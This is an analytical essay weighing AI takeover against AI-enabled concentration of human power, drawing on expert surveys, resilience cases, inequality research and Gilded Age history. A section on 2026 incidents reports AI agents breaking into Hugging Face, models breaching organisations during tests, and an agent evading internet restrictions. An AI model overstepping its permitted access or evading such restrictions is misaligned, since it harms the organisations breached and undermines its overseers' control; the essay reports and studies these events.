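In an AI takeover, AI systems escape their operators' control and pursue goals the operators don't want. Concentrated human power could come from AI that did exactly what its operators asked. Making AI more obedient would therefore reduce the risk of takeover but might increase the risk of concentrated human power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes harm that an AI system causes through its own decisions from harm that people do with its help, and places concentrated power among cases where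 the technology may behave as its operators intend.

Their most relevant endpoint is permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to get it back. It isn't clear whether a permanent human dictatorship would count, because at least one human would still have a lot of influence. An analysis limited to whether people stay in control of AI could therefore overlook which people are in control.

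Some cases belong to both categories. A philanthropist might leave his fortune to a foundation run by AI, with instructions to fund scientific research and reinvest the profits forever. No human would control the foundation after his death, although it would be doing what he had wanted. If it came to own a large part of the economy, people could lose power to it even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone.

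Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims one of these outcomes has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. They add that spreading powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe either. They are right about the burden of proof, and Stead and Hobbs's second and third conditions impose much the same burden. A chart showing that three companies own most of the world's AI computing power can support the first condition but not the other two.

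### How 272 experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

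Power centralisation was among the five most severe risks, with an average score of 3.47 out of 5. The top three, which included "dangerous AI capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", each scored 3.49, so the order means very little. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18% (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at 11% with practical and affordable safeguards. In a question open to everyone, 23.5% chose it as one of their three greatest concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

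These results show that many specialists take the subject seriously, but 18% is not a good estimate of the chance of permanent tyranny. "Catastrophic" could mean a global collapse of democracy, but it could also mean more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The experts also gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards. That may be partly because the financial threshold is low, and partly because people who study a danger tend to overrate it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and 79% of all the experts came from Europe or North America.

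The survey doesn't show whether the experts thought concentrated power was distinct from inequality. The risk was called "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its description included increased inequality. A separate item covered inequality and unemployment and also stayed above 10% with safeguards, so someone worried mainly about unequal incomes could have rated both highly. The experts also looked only as far as 2030, which is too soon to tell whether concentrated power would last, since even Vanderbilt's heirs took longer than that to spend his fortune.

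## What concentration does to societal resilience

The fourth premise in the case for concern is that a society where power stayed in a few hands for centuries would be worse at coping with disasters and correcting its mistakes. If it could still do both, the concentration would be less worrying. The premise is hard to test for resilience as a whole, because a society can be good at one part of resilience and bad at another.

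In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, partly on its evidence. The first credible public warning came in 2009, when the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* reported the problem, and the High Court confirmed it in 2019. Branches kept operating throughout, but most of the convictions stood until Parliament quashed them in 2024. Because the Post Office used the system, held its records and brought most of the prosecutions, the accused had to rely on it for the evidence they needed to defend themselves.

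| Part of resilience | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Absorbing a shock | How far something vital, such as the food supply, falls at the worst moment |
| Keeping functions running | How long hospitals, payments or electricity stay below a usable level |
| Noticing errors | Time from the mistake to the first credible public report |
| Correcting errors | Time from that report to a new policy or new people in charge |

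### Dependence on a few providers

On 20 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of an important database in Virginia. Signal, Snapchat, Venmo, several British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority had trouble. According to Amazon, its automation couldn't repair the fault, so engineers had to fix it by hand, and full recovery took most of a day.

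Big providers are often more reliable than the small systems they replace. Suppose 100 services run their own computers, and each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. If they all move to one provider that is down 0.5% of the time, each service has half as much downtime. But all 100 now fail together for about 44 hours a year, whereas before, even half of them would almost never have failed at once. If the services could switch instantly between two such providers that failed independently, they would be down only when both providers were, which is about 13 minutes a year. Real providers share suppliers and software, so the benefit would be smaller.

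Amazon still had engineers who understood the system. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that companies that replace staff with AI may lose this understanding without realising it. The AI's output looks fine, so managers conclude that they no longer need the skill behind it and hire fewer junior staff. When something unfamiliar breaks years later, hardly anyone knows why the system was built as it was.

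Rohde's paper has no new data but draws on a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools on their own large projects but believed the tools had sped them up. Coding models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant to Rohde's argument, since managers who can't tell how much AI is helping are unlikely to know what skills they are losing. AI might diagnose failures better than the departed staff would have, but that doesn't help when the AI itself has failed.

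### Fewer independent critics

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and India has had nothing on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests and no newspaper could contradict them, so at the famine's peak the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

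Critics dispute borderline cases, such as Bihar in 1966–67 and Niger in 2005. Famines are also rare, and democracies differ from dictatorships in many other ways. Comparing states within one country avoids some of these differences. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that Indian state governments gave out more food after a bad harvest where more people read newspapers. But newspapers seem better at exposing sudden disasters than slow ones. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary deprivation caused so many more deaths in India than in China that the excess matched the toll of China's famine every eight years or so.

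Sen argues that democracies prevent famine because a free press tells rulers what is happening and elections give them a reason to act on it. A future autocrat could use satellites and AI to count the grain accurately, which would make him less dependent on a free press for information. But he would still lack the incentive that elections provide, so he might know that people were starving and delay helping them.

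In a democracy, rich people can reduce the number of independent critics by buying news organisations. Krugman points out in *Against Oligarchy, Part II* that three of America's four richest men have bought major outlets or platforms and moved them to the right: Elon Musk with Twitter, Larry Ellison with CBS News and Jeff Bezos with the *Washington Post*. Ellison was also trying to take control of CNN. American journalists can still work elsewhere, so criticism is far less restricted than it was in China in 1959. A more realistic danger is that several outlets ignore the same subject, such as their owners' AI contracts.

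### Inequality and the power to remove leaders

A society that notices a bad decision may still need to remove the person who made it. Elected leaders can make this harder by intimidating journalists, ignoring courts and interfering with elections, a process political scientists call democratic erosion or backsliding. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) tested whether erosion is more common in unequal countries. The study covered 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020 and used experts' ratings to identify 23 episodes of erosion, in which checks by voters and civil society weakened along with checks by courts or legislatures.

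In their simplest model, the chance that a country is eroding in a given year is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4.934 − 0.067G))

where G is the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sweden, at 26.4, has a predicted risk of 4%. The United States, at 38.4, has a risk of 8.4%, and South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, has a risk of 31%. The association also appeared with other measures of inequality, after allowing for political polarisation, and when Rau and Stokes looked at changes within countries over time. The wealth share of the top 1% predicted erosion slightly better than any other measure, which matters here because AI fortunes are so concentrated at the top. Older democracies were no safer than young ones.

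*Economics and/or politics?* (2025), a blog post, added the form of government to the same data. Presidential democracies began to erode in 14 of 488 country-years (2.9%), and parliamentary ones in 4 of 1,115 (0.4%). The estimated effect of inequality hardly changed, but having a directly elected president raised the risk about as much as 16 extra Gini points would, which is more than the gap between Sweden and the United States. The form of government may therefore matter at least as much as income inequality to whether a democracy erodes.

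None of this establishes that inequality causes democratic erosion. *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, another blog post, calls the result purely correlational. It reports similar comparisons within countries over time, using several measures of democracy, and finds mixed and mostly tiny effects. *Reinvestigating the Reciprocal Relationship between Democracy and Income Inequality* (Knutsen, 2015) finds no robust effect of inequality on democratic stability after allowing for the possibility that democracy itself reduces inequality. *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective* (Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon, 2025) describes earlier results as mixed and inconsistent. Studies may disagree partly because they examine different outcomes. For example, a country's general level of democracy can stay much the same while an elected leader starts to weaken the courts.

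Schechtl (2025) compared the 50 American states, which avoids many of the differences between countries. When a state's wealth became more unequal, its democracy score tended to fall, and the association was strongest for the share of wealth held by the very richest. This gives some support to Rau and Stokes's thesis, but something else that changed in those states at the same time could explain the result. Together, these studies suggest that inequality is a plausible risk factor for democratic decline, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

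Rau and Stokes argue that people who feel left behind lose confidence in courts and legislatures, and then care less when a leader attacks those institutions. If this is right, concentrated wealth can erode democracy even when the rich don't want it to. AI billionaires could contribute to the damage while spending heavily to defeat the leader who benefits.

### Trust when a crisis comes

Many responses to a crisis depend on strangers cooperating. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories during the COVID-19 pandemic and found fewer infections where people had more trust in one another and in their government. Official scores for pandemic preparedness didn't predict infections.

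Gilman argues in *A Republic of Owners* that people who think the economy is rigged come to see political opponents as threats, which makes the state fragile. But studies disagree about whether inequality lowers support for democracy, according to *Enough is enough?* by Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues. In an online experiment by Akihiro Nishi and colleagues, people repeatedly chose whether to pay to help their neighbours in a network. Unequal starting wealth did little harm by itself, but players cooperated less when they could see how much the others had. A few trillionaires might therefore damage trust more when everyone can look up their wealth than when it is less visible.

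Strong institutions may compensate for some of this. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a research review, cites a study in which countries with stronger rule of law had a lower risk of democratic backsliding during the pandemic.

### Has inequality brought down whole societies?

Peter Turchin argues that societies become unstable when ordinary people get poorer, the state runs short of money, and more people want elite positions than can have them. In 2010 he predicted that instability in the United States would peak around 2020. The country had a pandemic and huge protests that year, and a mob stormed the Capitol in January 2021. The forecast was impressive, but it was only one, and "instability" covers many possible events. If AI took over the work of young lawyers and analysts, Turchin's theory would predict trouble from the ambitious graduates who were displaced.

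Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on a database of more than 440 societies over 5,000 years. Publishers Weekly's review describes his idea of diminishing returns on extraction, in which elites competing for a limited number of high positions take more and more from everyone else. One example is Çatalhöyük, a huge prehistoric settlement in what is now Turkey, which began to empty soon after signs of a new elite appeared. But all ancient states eventually ended and most were unequal, so a list of collapses can't by itself show whether inequality caused them. Kemp also argues that collapse can leave ordinary people better off. He thinks people in Somalia, for example, did better without their dictatorship, even with warlords fighting for power (Kirkus Reviews).

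HANDY, a mathematical model that Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published in 2014, describes one way this could happen. It divides people into commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who do none. Stored wealth w changes according to

dw/dt = δ·x·y − C₁ − C₂

where x is the number of commoners, y is the stock of natural resources, δ is how fast each commoner turns resources into wealth, and C₁ and C₂ are what commoners and elites consume. Each member of the elite may consume many times what a commoner does. If elites take too much, commoners starve, production falls, and eventually the elites starve too. Because the elites starve last, they carry on as usual while the damage is still repairable.

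That delay is the most useful idea in the model. The model is weak as a forecast because it wasn't fitted to any real society, and because it assumes that elites produce nothing and never change policy, which makes trouble very likely. The study used NASA research tools, but NASA said it hadn't requested or reviewed the study.

AI would also break HANDY's assumption that production depends on commoners' labor. If machines did the work, elites could let commoners starve without starving themselves. Collapse in HANDY at least ends the elites' excessive consumption, but nothing would force them to stop in an automated version of the model.

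### An Oxford economist's worst case

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) presents a scenario of this kind as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. In this scenario, three processes make the damage worse. First, governments competing with other countries exempt AI companies from normal rules, and the companies absorb industries such as energy and logistics until they can punish a country by denying it essential software. Second, elites who no longer need workers or soldiers stop supporting public schools and welfare. Third, people who expect machines to outcompete them stop learning difficult skills, so human productivity collapses. Carvalho thinks GDP could shrink in this scenario, and the closest precedent he gives is the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies.

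Carvalho doesn't estimate a probability, and the scenario requires many things to go wrong. Carvalho acknowledges that the first process depends on competitors being unable to catch up. The loss of skills seems the most relevant to resilience, because it could happen gradually in a country that still held elections and would leave people less able to manage if the machines failed.

He also cites a survey that suggests people may be slow to prepare. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves.

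### How concentration could make a society safer

A small group can sometimes agree on precautions that a large one couldn't. In 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, which was easier because few laboratories could do the work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build advanced AI and found that adding teams generally made disaster more likely, because each team cut back on safety to avoid losing. 80,000 Hours adds that war between great powers would no longer be a danger if one country held all the power, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to silence or torture their critics.

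Concentrated wealth can pay for protection too. Matthew Kahn studied natural disasters in 73 countries and found that richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. A billionaire can also act before a government has approved a budget. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX used its Starlink satellites to keep much of the country online.

These are serious arguments, and the one about misuse is probably the best. Suppose each company with a dangerous model has a 2% chance of carelessly releasing it. With ten independent companies, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. Now suppose the model has a hidden flaw, and each independent group that examines it has a 30% chance of finding it. One group misses the flaw 70% of the time, but ten groups all miss it only 3% of the time. So it is safer to have few people who can release something dangerous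 and many who can inspect it. If a single company did both, a careless release would be less likely, but a hidden flaw would be more likely to go unnoticed.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could also reduce these dangers without a dictatorship, and that some precautions help with both problems. Auditing an AI system's goals, for example, makes it harder for either a person or the AI itself to tamper with them. The claim about secure rulers is weak because nothing stops a ruler that secure from being cruel out of spite or ideology.

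When a private company helps protect a society, its owner may also decide how that protection is used. In September 2022 Musk refused a request to switch on Starlink near Sevastopol for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet, saying it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His caution may have been wise, but neither Ukrainians nor Americans had elected him to make that judgement. Kahn also found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions, so his study is less reassuring about concentration than about wealth.

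*The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) argues that concentrated wealth threatens national security by corrupting democracies' foreign relations, and that foreign policy experts have missed this. It describes a lunch at the June 2026 G7 summit where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of Donald Trump. The seating shows status and access rather than control. Starlink is better evidence for the paper's concern, because the company's owner decided whether an ally's military operation could use the network.

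### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 are a small test of who notices errors, who decides what to do, and who can force a correction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The public first heard about the attack from the victim, when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, so some of those errors may have stayed out of public view for months.

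The companies then decided for themselves what to do. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic wrote that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused more of its work after another agent evaded internet restrictions in September, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. These decisions were expensive, and the companies made them faster than a legislature could have.

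But the companies could also end the pauses whenever they chose. The Federal Trade Commission could demand information, and a Senate inquiry could embarrass OpenAI, but neither the voluntary White House accord nor California's reporting law could force a company to stop training models.

This gives some support both to the view that concentration makes coordination easier and to the view that it leaves fewer independent organisations to notice problems. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman agreed, according to ANI. That agreement would have been harder to arrange among 50 companies, though even a handful didn't all agree, as Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Noticing the break-in depended on having independent organisations. If Hugging Face had belonged to OpenAI, it might have reported the break-in only to its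 owner. The Next Web reported that Nvidia, which supplies chips to OpenAI, confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face.

### Recovering from the Gilded Age

Democracies have recovered from concentrated wealth before. *How to Contain the Oligarchs* (Lingelbach and Rodríguez Guerra, 2026) finds examples from ancient Greece to the New Deal. *How America's oligarchy has paved the road to fascism* (Reich) says the United States has twice rewritten its rules to limit the political power of the rich. The reforms that followed the Gilded Age depended on several groups that could each pressure the industrialists.

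Workers could stop production. In 1902 about 140,000 coal miners in Pennsylvania went on strike for five months, and cities faced a winter without enough fuel. After President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to have the army run the mines, the owners accepted arbitration, which gave the miners a 10% raise.

Journalists could find out what companies had done. Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, which *McClure's Magazine* began publishing in 1902, used court records and testimony that the company couldn't withdraw. Tarbell's father was an independent oil producer whom Rockefeller had put under pressure. Other businessmen, including merchants and farmers who paid high railway rates, also had reasons to fight the trusts. Voters could then reward politicians who took their side. In 1913 the states ratified amendments that allowed a federal income tax and let voters, instead of state legislatures,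 choose US senators.

The recovery was slow and incomplete. Rockefeller and his partners formed the Standard Oil trust in 1882, and the Supreme Court didn't break up the company until 1911. Southern states were taking the vote away from most Black citizens in the same period, so many of the people who most needed reform had no say in it. Taxes on the richest reached their highest level only during the Second World War. The gains also proved reversible. Krugman reports that the 400 richest Americans' share of the nation's wealth rose from 0.8% in 1982 to 3.7% in 2025.

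Of these sources of pressure, strikes are the most vulnerable to AI, since a mine run by machines wouldn't need 140,000 miners. Votes don't depend on anyone's job, so they should stay effective longer, provided the people in power keep counting them. Reporters could use AI to read far more court records than Tarbell did, but a company that planned with AI systems might have fewer employees who could leak a document. Pressure from rival elites may last the longest, because companies that buy AI will resent high prices much as farmers resented the railways. But elites usually want a better deal for themselves, and everyone else needed strikes and votes to gain much.

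### Spare capacity and the right to object

The two aims that follow from these weaknesses are redundancy and contestability. Redundancy means keeping a spare, such as a second supplier or staff who can still do the work by hand. Contestability means that someone can challenge or replace the people in charge.

Redundancy costs money every day and looks wasteful until something breaks. A hospital with two AI suppliers has to pay both, train its staff on both, and practise switching between them, because an untested backup may not work. Netflix shuts down some of its servers during working hours to check that its service survives. Most organisations have too little reason to invest in redundancy, since their customers bear much of the loss when a system fails. If an outage would cost a bank $1 million and its customers $10 million, the bank will spend too little on preventing it. European Union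 law has therefore required banks since January 2025 to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. Spreading the most dangerous AI abilities to more companies would also be a kind of redundancy, but the added risk of misuse could easily outweigh the benefit.

Contestability slows decisions. A country that needs several institutions to approve an emergency measure may act too late, and rivals can block good decisions as well as bad ones. Holding leaders to account after the emergency avoids some of this delay, but it works only if they give up their powers. The Roman Republic tried to get both speed and accountability by appointing dictators for no more than six months. For about three centuries they generally stepped down on time. Then Sulla and Caesar, who each had an army loyal to him personally, ignored the limit.
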